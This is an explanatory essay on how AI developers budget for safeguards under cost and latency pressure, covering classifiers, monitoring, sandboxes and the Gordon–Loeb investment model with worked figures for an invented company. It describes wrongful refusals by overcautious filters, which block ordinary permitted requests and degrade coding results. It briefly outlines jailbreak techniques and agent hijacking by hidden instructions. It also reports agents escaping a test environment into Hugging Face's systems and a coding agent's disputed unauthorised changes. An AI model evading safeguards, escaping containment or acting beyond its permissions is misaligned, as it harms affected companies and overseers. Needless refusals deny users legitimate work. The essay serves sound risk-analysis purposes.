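# How much developers should spend on AI safeguards under cost and latency pressure

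## What AI safeguards are and what they cost

An AI safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system in use. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for help building a weapon and a rule that an employee must approve a payment before a program sends it. Some of the harm comes from users who intend it, and some from the system's own mistakes. How much to spend on preventing it is as much an economic question as a technical one, and the economic question is older than today's AI. Since about 2000, researchers have studied how much a firm should spend to protect its data and why firms so often don't use good protections that are available to them.

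Developers build AI models, and deployers put those models into products such as a coding tool or a customer-service assistant. One company can do both. Either way, it has a limited budget and users who dislike waiting, so it cannot run every safeguard at full strength on every request. It has to choose which safeguards to run, on which requests, and how strict to make them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such choice, which became public in June 2026. The model underlying Claude Fable 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards, and it set its filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls after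 learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone for almost three weeks, until July 1. By Anthropic's account, the bypass exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could do as well. The new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which makes the product worse for honest programmers.

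### Where safeguards act

In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests, including disguised ones, and adjusts it until it declines them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, treat a safer model as the first line of defence. It is also the cheapest per request, because the company doesn't have to run anything besides the model. But developers can train against a failure only once they have an example of it, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get a harmful answer out of a trained model. One crowd-sourced effort that Bengio and colleagues describe collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give this weakness as their reason for adding separate monitors to Google's Gemini.

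The next safeguard is checking requests and answers, usually with a classifier, a model that labels them as harmful or harmless. If the label is "harmful", the system blocks the exchange or passes it to a less capable model. Checking only the request or only the answer misses some attacks, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* when they attacked an earlier Anthropic system. Some attackers disguised the request by scattering fragments of a harmful question through computer code and having the model reassemble them. Others disguised the answer by having the model write in riddles or use code words for chemicals. The newer classifier checks the answer together with the request, a few words at a time, while the model is still writing.

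Monitoring after the fact starts once the user has the answer, so it cannot prevent the first harm. But it can find patterns that no single request reveals, and the company can then close the account. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, and the model briefly assesses whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute, because the system still holds the processed conversation in memory and the assessment is only a few words long. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1 percent of harmless conversations. These figures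 measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both miss. However, the method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other tools had not.

Some business customers do not let the developer keep their conversations, which makes this kind of monitoring harder. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes a product, in public beta since November, that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. Monitoring is also valuable for what the company learns from it. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps, and reports using each case to strengthen its other safeguards.

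A company can also limit who can use a system and which tools the system can use. Anthropic offers the model behind Fable 5 to a small number of trusted organisations as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Limits on tools matter most for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A deployer can run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot post to the internet or change files elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues rate this as effective, but an agent in a sandbox cannot do some of the jobs people want from it.

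Human review is the slowest safeguard and the hardest to scale. A person either approves an action before the system takes it or later reviews cases that a monitor has flagged. Waiting for approval may be worthwhile in medicine or finance, but it is impractical in a chat service with millions of users. Bengio and colleagues add that reviewers tend to trust the machine more than they should.

Because each safeguard fails in its own way, developers combine them, a practice called "defence in depth". This complicates the budget because the value of a safeguard depends on which others are already running. A second filter that misses the same attacks as the first adds almost nothing, however well it scores by itself.

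### Four costs

The first cost is building and testing the safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues tested their system with more than 1,700 hours of attacks by people trying to break it. This cost does not depend on traffic, so it is higher per request for smaller deployers. If a filter costs $500,000 to develop, that is a twentieth of a cent per request over a billion requests, but five cents per request over ten million, which may be more than the answer costs to generate. Small deployers therefore have good reason to rely on the developer's safeguards instead of building their own.

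Developing safeguards is an ongoing cost, because attackers adapt, new models have new abilities, and first versions are often crude. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Part of the development therefore happened after release, while users put up with the blocking. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, produced new training data, then retrained and retested the classifier. In the company's tests, the updated system diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

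The second cost is computing. A classifier uses computing power on every request it checks, so the bill rises with traffic. The usual measure is overhead, the extra computing as a percentage of what the system would need without the safeguard. Kramár and colleagues note that checking everything with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. Much cheaper designs exist. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company cut its overhead from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent.

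Latency, the time a user or program waits for a response, needs to be considered separately from money, because an inexpensive check can still be slow. Small classifiers are fast. *RealGuard* (2026) reports about 29 milliseconds per input for a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and about 68 for one with eight billion. Users are unlikely to notice that delay in a single chat reply, but an agent that makes 200 calls in a row, each waiting for the larger classifier, loses almost 14 seconds. Monitoring after the fact adds no delay for the user, which is a large part of its appeal.

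Finally, safeguards block some harmless requests, a mistake called wrongful refusal. The day after Fable 5 came out, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and the system switched to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Mistakes like this are partly deliberate, because the company chooses the classifier score at which to block a request. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The problem is especially bad in cybersecurity because people defending a network ask much the same questions as people attacking it.

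Safeguards that wrongly step in can also lower a product's quality without a visible refusal. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares two versions of a later Anthropic model on 66 technical tasks, none of them about cybersecurity. The underlying model was the same, but the version with fewer safeguards scored 60.9 percent and the one with more scored 55.8. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks where its cybersecurity filters stepped in. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than five points. Anthropic reports that the filters on the public version, Fable 5.1, block harmless requests less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but still block some out of caution.

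Computing, delay, wrongful refusals and human review all grow with traffic. The amount of human review depends on how many cases reach reviewers, and a monitor that looks accurate can still send them far too many.

### Losses, margins and other people

To judge whether these costs are worthwhile, a company needs to estimate the harm the safeguards prevent. Economists start from expected loss, the probability of an incident multiplied by its cost. If a bicycle is worth $600 and the chance that someone steals it this year is 5 percent, the expected loss is $30. This is an average over many owners or many years. It gives a first limit on spending, since paying $40 a year for protection would be a poor deal even if it prevented every theft.

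An average is little help in deciding how much protection to buy below that limit. That decision depends on comparing marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of protection, with marginal benefit, the loss that unit prevents. In a small flat, the first $20 smoke alarm does a great deal of good, but a tenth at the same price adds almost nothing. It makes sense to stop buying alarms once another would not be worth its price, even though alarms as a whole save lives.

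Both comparisons give the wrong answer if the buyer counts only some of the harm. A driver who puts off replacing worn brakes saves the price of the repair, while pedestrians and other drivers bear part of the risk. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. For an AI company, external harm is harm to anyone other than the company and its paying customers, such as a person who loses their savings to a fraudster who used the model, or a hospital whose computers an attacker shuts down.

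### An invented company

Fernhill is an invented company, with round figures to make the arithmetic easy to follow. It runs an AI assistant and, for simplicity, has at most one serious incident a year.

| Fernhill without safeguards | Figure |
|---|---|
| Requests per year | 1 billion |
| Cost of inference (running the model) per request | half a cent |
| Cost of inference per year | $5 million |
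| Chance of a serious incident in a year | 40% |
| Cost of an incident to Fernhill | $5 million |
| Cost of an incident to other people | $20 million |
| Expected loss to Fernhill per year | $2 million |
| Expected external harm per year | $8 million |

Each percent of overhead costs Fernhill $50,000 a year. Each percentage point cut from the chance of an incident saves Fernhill $50,000 in expected losses and saves other people $200,000. If we ignore building costs, delay and refusals, a filter with 10 percent overhead has to lower the chance of an incident from 40 percent to 30 percent for Fernhill to break even. If Fernhill counted everyone's losses, lowering it to 38 percent would be enough.

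Wrongful blocks and human review also become substantial burdens at this scale. A filter that wrongly blocks one in a thousand harmless requests blocks about a million a year. A monitor that falsely flags 1 percent of harmless traffic raises about ten million false alarms a year, if each request is a separate conversation. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 people working full time, and their wages would far exceed the $5 million that Fernhill spends on running the model. Reviewers can read only the most urgent alerts, which is why systems like that of Zhang and colleagues assign urgency scores.

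### Three meanings of "how much"

People who disagree about how much a company like Fernhill should spend on safeguards are often answering different questions. Its finance director will probably ask how much spending would leave the company best off financially. That amount, the private optimum, minimises the total of the company's own losses and its spending on safeguards. It cannot exceed $2 million a year, because Fernhill expects to lose no more than that with no protection at all. Under the Gordon–Loeb model, a standard formula from the economics of information security, it is well below that limit.

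A regulator, or a neighbour of the hospital, has reason to ask what is best for everyone. The social optimum is the level of safeguard spending that minimises the sum of that spending and everyone's losses. Here the expected harm at stake is $10 million a year. Spending less than the social optimum is underinvestment, even if that amount is best for Fernhill's own finances.

Under the remaining meaning, the company or a government decides that the chance of a certain kind of disaster must stay below a fixed ceiling, say one in a thousand a year, and the company pays whatever that takes. Large developers have published safety frameworks that work roughly like this for the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons. Once a model reaches a given level of ability, the frameworks require certain safeguards before release. Bengio and colleagues point out that these frameworks seldom state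 the ceiling as a number, which makes it hard to tell whether a developer has met it. The company still chooses its mix of safeguards by cost, but cost no longer determines how much risk is acceptable. If no mix that Fernhill can afford gets the risk low enough, the product stays off the market.

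## Estimating the losses that safeguards prevent

To estimate its expected loss without safeguards, a company can list the kinds of incident that could occur, give each one a yearly frequency and a cost, multiply the two, and add up the results. Security specialists call the total the annualised loss expectancy:

annualised loss = sum of (incidents per year × cost per incident)

An AI company's list of incidents that could cause losses might start with harmful answers, such as medical advice that injures a user, and data leaks, such as an assistant showing one customer's records to another. An attacker can also hijack an agent by giving it instructions, perhaps hidden in a web page it reads, that make it delete files or send money. Criminal misuse occurs when a fraudster or hacker uses a product that is working as designed.

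Each incident should appear on the list only once. A hijacked agent that leaks customer records could go under two headings, so Fernhill counts it only under agents. Fernhill groups criminal misuse with harmful answers because its own costs from both are mainly legal. Most of the damage from misuse falls on other people and is not in this table.

| Type of incident | Chance in a year | Cost to Fernhill | Expected loss per year |
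|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer or criminal misuse | 20% | $2 million | $400,000 |
| Data leak | 15% | $4 million | $600,000 |
| Agent that damages or breaks into other systems | 5% | $20 million | $1 million |
| Total | 40% | $5 million on average | $2 million |

The chances add up to 40 percent because Fernhill has at most one serious incident a year. Half of the expected loss comes from a type of incident that Fernhill expects only once in twenty years.

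Few companies have enough serious incidents to estimate these chances from their own records, but they can split each chance into steps that are easier to observe. Suppose Fernhill sees about 50 serious attempts a year to extract customer data, one in a hundred succeeds, and 30 percent of the successes expose enough data to cost millions. Multiplying 50 by 0.01 by 0.3 gives 0.15 costly leaks a year, the 15 percent in the table. Fernhill can count attempts in its logs and measure the success rate by having staff attack the system, so it can check two of the three numbers before a leak occurs.

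### What real incidents have cost

Public figures for the cost of AI incidents are scarce, and most cover only part of the loss. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is unusually well documented. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. By early August, OpenAI had spent 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on the investigation, which included searching more than 7 billion logs. Three outside experts estimated that this computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million, and probably about $7 million (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). The range is wide because the value depends on which chips OpenAI used. OpenAI may also have taken the computing from its research budget instead of buying more, in which case the loss would be delayed research.

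The investigation cost $7 million, or about a tenth of a cent per log. At that rate, Fernhill would pay about $1 million to search a year of its own traffic. This is a first guess, since an agent's log may be much longer than a chat request.

OpenAI had other costs too. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and introduced stricter monitoring and isolation, which increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20 percent. OpenAI said that these measures were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, so an estimate of the attack's losses should not include their whole cost. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, which OpenAI had not agreed to when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. An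 opening demand is weak evidence of the actual damage. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in late September, according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026), so an estimate made in August would have left out the legal costs.

The victim's expenses can be large even when the intruder takes little. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. But the agents had scattered code from their hacking test across the company's systems, and it closely resembled the tools that real intruders leave behind. Whenever the staff could not tell the two apart, they rebuilt the system, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*.

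Outages are easier to price. A shop that normally sells $100,000 worth of goods an hour loses up to $600,000 in sales in a six-hour outage, less whatever customers come back to buy. It can be harder to decide whether AI caused the outage. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes several serious outages on Amazon's retail site in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour one that blocked checkout for millions of customers. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting initially named changes made with AI tools as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. The cause of a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business in December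 2025 is also disputed. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes it to unauthorised changes by a coding agent, while Amazon attributes it to user error. Accepting Amazon's account of both cases leads to a lower estimate of how often AI incidents occur.

Settlement terms are often secret, so an estimator has to use figures from similar cases. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, agreed to settle lawsuits from families who blamed chatbots for harm to their children, including a 14-year-old's suicide. The parties did not disclose the terms, according to the newspaper Dawn. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026) reports that four social media companies each paid between about $2 million and $9 million to a rural school district in Kentucky, which had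 argued that their products were addictive and had helped cause a mental health crisis among teenagers. Fernhill could use those amounts as a rough check on its $2 million estimate for a harmful answer, but the defendants were far larger companies and faced a different claim.

### What the surveys measure

The latest large survey, IBM's annual study of data breaches, puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, and at $6 million where the attacker used AI (*One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled*, 2026). The $6 million figure is a poor estimate of the cost of a failure in an AI product, because most of those attackers used AI to impersonate people or to improve malicious software, and the victim may not have had an AI product.

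IBM's figures on attacks against AI systems are closer to what Fernhill needs. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that these attacks made up 21 percent of breaches, up from 13 percent a year earlier. The most expensive kind, in which an attacker extracts sensitive data from a model, cost $6.07 million on average. However, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the most common causes were ordinary weaknesses in the software and cloud accounts around the model. A classifier that checks the model's answers doesn't fix a badly configured cloud account, so Fernhill should exclude losses from such weaknesses when it estimates what a classifier prevents.

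The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data for IBM. It studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 and interviewed more than 3,550 security staff and senior managers, according to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026). The previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), explains the method. Interviewees marked each cost on a number line instead of giving an exact figure. The researchers added up the costs of detecting the breach, notifying people, responding and losing business, and extrapolated the value of lost customers. They excluded very small and very large breaches, leaving those of 2,960 to 113,620 records. IBM warns that the sample was not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

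Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the study can help fill in the cost column of Fernhill's table but not the chance column. The 21 percent is the share of breaches that hit AI systems, not a company's chance of having such a breach.

Frequency and cost can also move in opposite directions. In the United States, IBM's average cost per breach rose 11 percent, to $11.5 million, but the insurance broker Marsh found that cyber claims from US and Canadian businesses fell 29 percent in 2025 (CFO Brew, 2026). If both figures applied to the same companies, expected losses would have fallen by about a fifth (0.71 × 1.11 = 0.79), even though each breach cost more on average. Cost trends also differ between countries. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that the average cost of a breach in Britain fell to £3.13 million in the same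 year that the global average reached a record high.

Many of these figures come from companies with something to sell. IBM sells security software, and its study finds that organisations using AI in their security work had breaches that cost almost $2 million less. The tools may explain some of the difference, but organisations that buy them probably differ in other ways, such as having larger security teams. The consultancy EY (2025) surveyed 975 executives and found that 99 percent of their organisations had lost money to AI-related risks. The average loss of $4.4 million is a total per company, not a cost per incident, and EY defines losses broadly. In a later article, it includes time and capital sunk into pilot projects, though no filter or monitor would have prevented a failed pilot.

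### Eight difficulties with the budget

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland, developed the Gordon–Loeb model. Their 2026 paper with Lei Zhou, *Cybersecurity Budgeting*, lists eight difficulties that organisations face in setting a budget. The University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) summarises them.

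As Gordon explains to Palin in *Maryland Professors Weigh Up Cyber Risks*, security saves costs instead of earning revenue, so its savings are hard to see. If Fernhill has a quiet year, its finance director cannot tell whether the filters stopped an attack or nobody tried one. The director may then cut the security budget just when the filters are preventing the most losses.

The inputs to the calculation are also hard to estimate. The probability of a breach is extremely uncertain, potential losses are hard to price, especially catastrophic ones, and it is difficult to measure how much risk each extra dollar removes. Any estimate goes out of date as attacks grow more sophisticated. The company's own accounts also understate the harm, because some of it falls on customers and suppliers.

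The remaining two problems are about how companies work, and better data would not solve them. The chief financial officer often controls the money while the head of security is responsible for the result, and disclosure rules create extra compliance work for publicly traded companies.

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou recommend updating the estimates as new information comes in. Under their model, the budget should generally be no more than 37 percent of the expected loss, so an estimate of that loss that is ten times too high makes the ceiling ten times too high.

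### Why AI makes the estimate harder

Developers have only a short record of incidents from which to estimate losses. *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the attack on Hugging Face as the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. In June 2026, an estimate based only on past incidents would have put the frequency of such attacks at zero. Even for more common incidents, a few years without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance is 40 percent, as at Fernhill, about one company in five will still get through three years without an incident (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22).

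Rare, large losses make this worse. A company with Fernhill's risks has a 60 percent chance of going ten years without the agent incident that makes up half of its expected loss. If it averaged its losses over those ten years, it would probably conclude that it needs only half as much protection as it really does. IBM's average has a similar gap because the researchers left out the largest breaches.

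Attackers, unlike fires, also look for ways around the filters they meet. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* (2022) points out that a system that today's technology protects well may be vulnerable again later. The attackers' success rate that Fernhill measures in a test this spring may therefore be too low by autumn.

New models can change both how often incidents happen and how much they cost. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. Years of incident data from chatbots that could barely write a working exploit are of little use for estimating losses from a model like that. A developer therefore needs to redo the estimate for each major release, starting from what the new model can do in tests.

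Finally, AI incidents are seldom independent. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a jailbreak that works once will often work for everyone who learns of it. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak for Fernhill's assistant, 2,000 conversations use it before the staff close the gap, and one in a hundred of these leads to a claim that costs Fernhill $50,000. The loss is 20 claims, or $1 million, but an estimator who counts one jailbreak as one loss would enter $50,000. Estimators can also overstate losses by counting every jailbreak that testers find, although most never hurt anyone. The size of an incident may also take weeks to emerge. The attack on Hugging Face was first thought to involve one or two agents, but an independent review by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 had taken part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents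 attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### Working with ranges

A single figure such as $2 million therefore implies more precision than anyone has. It is more honest to give each input a low and a high value and recalculate the total. If Fernhill's staff think the chance of a serious agent incident is between 1 and 10 percent a year, the expected loss for that row is between $200,000 and $2 million. With the other two rows unchanged, the total is between $1.2 million and $3 million.

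A rough estimate is good enough for decisions that come out the same anywhere in that range, but other decisions change within it. Suppose Fernhill is considering a monitor for its agents that has 6 percent overhead, or $300,000 a year, and halves the chance of a $20 million agent incident.

| Yearly chance without the monitor | Loss prevented per year | Loss prevented minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | –$200,000 |
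| 3% | $300,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $1 million | $700,000 |

The monitor breaks even if the chance is 3 percent. At 1 percent it costs more than it saves, and at 10 percent it saves more than three times its cost. Fernhill's staff therefore only need to judge whether the chance is likely to be above or below 3 percent, which is much easier to argue about than the exact figure.

If they still cannot decide, they can weight the possibilities. If they consider 1 percent and 10 percent equally likely, the average chance is 5.5 percent, the monitor prevents an expected $550,000 a year, and Fernhill should buy it. If they are 80 percent sure that the low figure is right, the average drops to 2.8 percent and the monitor costs slightly more than it is expected to save. Even then, the high figure accounts for most of the expected loss, so dismissing it as unlikely would be a serious error.

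Fernhill could also pay for better information, for example by hiring outside testers to attack its agents. If the two figures are equally likely, buying the monitor straight away gains Fernhill an average of $250,000 in the first year. If a perfect test could reveal the true chance first, Fernhill would buy the monitor only in the 10 percent case and gain $700,000 half the time, an average of $350,000. For that year's decision, the test is worth at most the $100,000 difference, and a real test is worth less because it can be wrong.

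## Calculating a budget with the Gordon–Loeb model

To set a whole budget, rather than decide whether to buy one monitor, Fernhill also needs to know how quickly its risk falls as it spends more. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) modelled how a firm should use this information. They designed the model for protecting data such as customer lists, but noted that it could also help with protecting other assets.

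### The model

Vulnerability (v) is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no protection. The potential loss (L) is the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. The firm spends z dollars on protection, and the breach probability function, S(z, v), gives the probability of success that remains. The firm chooses the z that minimises

total cost = S(z, v) × L + z

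With no spending, the total cost is the expected loss, vL. If we treat attempts on Fernhill as certain, its v is the 40 percent chance of a serious incident in a year and its L is the $5 million that an incident costs. That gives the same expected loss as before, $2 million. Fernhill's z should cover every cost of the safeguards, including any business it loses through delay and wrongful refusals.

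Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the risk, but by less than the dollar before, and that enough money brings the risk as close to zero as the firm likes. They consider a single threat and a single period. Their firm is risk-neutral, which means it cares only about average cost, so it would be indifferent between losing $50 for certain and a 50 percent chance of losing $100. They exclude catastrophic losses because few people would be risk-neutral about those.

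Many curves fit these assumptions. Gordon and Loeb studied two classes:

power curve: S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

exponential curve: S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

On both curves, a larger α means each dollar buys more protection. On the power curve with β = 1, if $100,000 halves the risk, then $200,000 cuts it to a third and $300,000 to a quarter. A higher β makes the risk fall faster. On the exponential curve, if $100,000 halves the risk, then $200,000 cuts it to a quarter and $300,000 to an eighth.

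### When to stop spending

As with the smoke alarms, Fernhill should stop once more protection would not be worth its price. The total cost is lowest where the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. In calculus, this is where the slope of the total cost is zero:

–(dS/dz) × L = 1

If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar, the best budget is zero.

On the power curve with β = 1, the expected loss after spending z is vL / (αz + 1), and one more dollar prevents αvL / (αz + 1)² of it. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for z gives the budget:

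z = (√(αvL) – 1) / α

Suppose Fernhill estimates from its tests that the first $100,000 of safeguards would halve its risk. Then α is 0.00001 per dollar (one divided by 100,000), and αvL is 20. The square root of 20 is about 4.47. Subtracting 1 and dividing by α gives a best budget of about $347,000.

| Spending | Chance of an incident | Expected loss | Total cost | Loss prevented by the next dollar |
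|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $20.00 |
| $100,000 | 20% | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | $5.00 |
| $200,000 | 13.3% | $667,000 | $867,000 | $2.22 |
| $347,000 | 8.9% | $447,000 | $794,000 | $1.00 |
| $500,000 | 6.7% | $333,000 | $833,000 | $0.56 |
| $1,000,000 | 3.6% | $182,000 | $1,182,000 | $0.17 |

The best budget, $347,000, leaves Fernhill with a 9 percent chance of a serious incident each year. Cutting that chance to 3.6 percent would cost another $653,000 and reduce the expected loss by only $265,000. If Fernhill spent all of the $347,000 on computing, it could afford about 7 percent overhead.

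The total cost changes little near its lowest point. Any budget between $200,000 and $500,000 keeps Fernhill's total cost within $73,000 a year of the minimum, so Fernhill doesn't need to calculate the best budget precisely.

### How the budget changes with the inputs

The hardest number to estimate is α. Tests give a rough value, but the Gordon–Loeb model does not account for the possibility that attackers may adapt to a new safeguard. The next table keeps Fernhill's expected loss at $2 million and varies the cost of halving the risk.

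| Cost of halving the risk | α | Best budget | Remaining chance of an incident | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.0001 | $131,000 | 2.8% | $273,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.00001 | $347,000 | 8.9% | $794,000 |
| $500,000 | 0.000002 | $500,000 | 20% | $1,500,000 |
| $1 million | 0.000001 | $414,000 | 28.3% | $1,828,000 |
| $2 million | 0.0000005 | $0 | 40% | $2,000,000 |

The budget is largest when safeguards are moderately effective. Very effective safeguards require little spending, and very ineffective ones are not worth buying. The size of a company's safety budget is therefore not enough to tell whether the company is well protected.

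A wrong guess about α can cost little. If Fernhill spends $347,000 and halving the risk actually costs $1 million, its total cost is about $3,000 above the lowest possible. If halving the risk actually costs $10,000, Fernhill has spent far more than it needs to and is $130,000 worse off.

Errors in the expected loss also cause proportionally smaller errors in the budget, because the formula takes a square root. Fernhill estimates its expected loss at $1.2 million to $3 million, which gives a budget of $246,000 to $448,000.

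The shape of the curve affects the remaining risk more than the budget. If Fernhill's risk follows an exponential curve that also halves at $100,000, the best budget is $379,000, close to the earlier figure. But the remaining chance of an incident is 2.9 percent instead of 8.9 percent, and the total cost is $524,000. Fernhill could start to tell the curves apart by testing $200,000 worth of safeguards, at which point the chance of an incident would be 13.3 percent under the power curve and 10 percent under the exponential curve.

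### Where the 37 percent comes from

Gordon and Loeb proved their limit of about 37 percent of the expected loss for both curves. It is easiest to derive by writing the exponential curve as S = v × e^(–kz), where e is about 2.718 and k sets how fast the risk falls. (Gordon and Loeb's version is the same curve with k = –α ln v.) One more dollar now prevents kvL × e^(–kz) of expected loss. Setting that equal to 1 gives

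z = ln(kvL) / k

To express this as a share of the expected loss, divide by vL and write x for kvL, which is the loss that the very first dollar prevents:

best budget ÷ expected loss = ln(x) / x

If the first dollar spent prevents only one dollar of losses (x = 1), the share is zero. It is 35 percent at x = 2, 23 percent at x = 10 and under 5 percent at x = 100. The share equals ln(x)/x, whose slope, (1 – ln x)/x², is zero at x = e, so the share peaks there at 1/e, or 36.8 percent.

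A company at this peak spends 37 percent of its expected loss on safeguards and still expects to lose another 37 percent, so it ends up only 26 percent better off than if it had done nothing.

On the power curve, the highest possible share is 25 percent when β = 1 and about 30 percent when β = 2, and it approaches 37 percent as β grows. Gordon and Loeb note that the limit also holds on this curve if some of the risk remains no matter how much is spent.

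The 37 percent is therefore a ceiling, and most companies should spend well below it. Fernhill's ceiling is $736,000, more than twice its best budget. Spending that much would raise its total cost by $181,000 a year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the ceiling to controls on AI agents, such as human review and automatic cut-offs, and calls spending more than about a third of the expected harm over-insuring. But the ceiling holds only if spending reduces risk along the kind of curve the model assumes. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2024), where Gordon and Loeb developed the model, describes it as a framework for comparing marginal costs and benefits and warns that there is "no silver bullet" for finding the right amount to spend.

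### When the ceiling holds

*IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (Baryshnikov, 2012) and *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) extended the result beyond the original curves. The ceiling holds whenever the breach probability function is log-convex in spending, meaning that each extra dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it.

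Lelarge's proof starts with a company that has reached its best budget, z, and still has an expected loss of R dollars. The last dollar spent prevented one dollar of loss, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains. Because the curve is log-convex, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction of the loss remaining at the time, so the original expected loss was at least R × e^(z/R). The budget divided by the original loss is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(–z/R), which never exceeds 1/e.

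Lelarge also explains why real protections might produce such a curve. If the protections work independently, each one multiplies the remaining risk by some fraction. A sensible buyer starts with those that remove the largest percentage of the remaining risk per dollar, so later purchases remove less per dollar. Lelarge assumes a company can buy protections in any quantity, even a fraction of a filter.

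In *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) reverse the condition, crediting Baryshnikov with showing that log-convexity is necessary for the 37 percent result. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) presents it as sufficient, which is all that Lelarge's proof establishes. A company whose curve is not log-convex may still do best by spending less than 37 percent, but the proof does not guarantee this.

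### Why the most vulnerable system may not deserve the most money

On the power curve, it is right to spend most on the weakest system, because a given sum removes the same percentage of the risk whatever the starting point, and so prevents more loss where the risk is higher. The same allocation can be badly wrong on the exponential curve.

Suppose Fernhill has three internal tools with vulnerabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent. Each has a potential loss of $400,000, and its risk follows an exponential curve with α = 0.00001. Spending $47,000 on the least vulnerable tool prevents only $26,000 of expected loss, because its expected loss was already low. The same sum prevents $56,000 on the tool at 50 percent and $17,000 on the one at 90 percent, so it is worth spending only on the tool at 50 percent. In an example with the same potential loss and α, Gordon and Loeb find that spending pays only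 when vulnerability is between roughly 10 and 70 percent.

The exponential curve represents systems that are very expensive to protect once they are very exposed. Gordon and Loeb's example is a company's secret plan to sell one of its divisions. Even mild protection could cost too much, because the company would have to monitor the many employees and business contacts who may know about the plan. An AI agent that reads any web page and can also send payments may be similar, since an attacker can hide instructions in countless places. If so, another filter may not be worth the money, and Fernhill might do better to stop the agent from sending payments.

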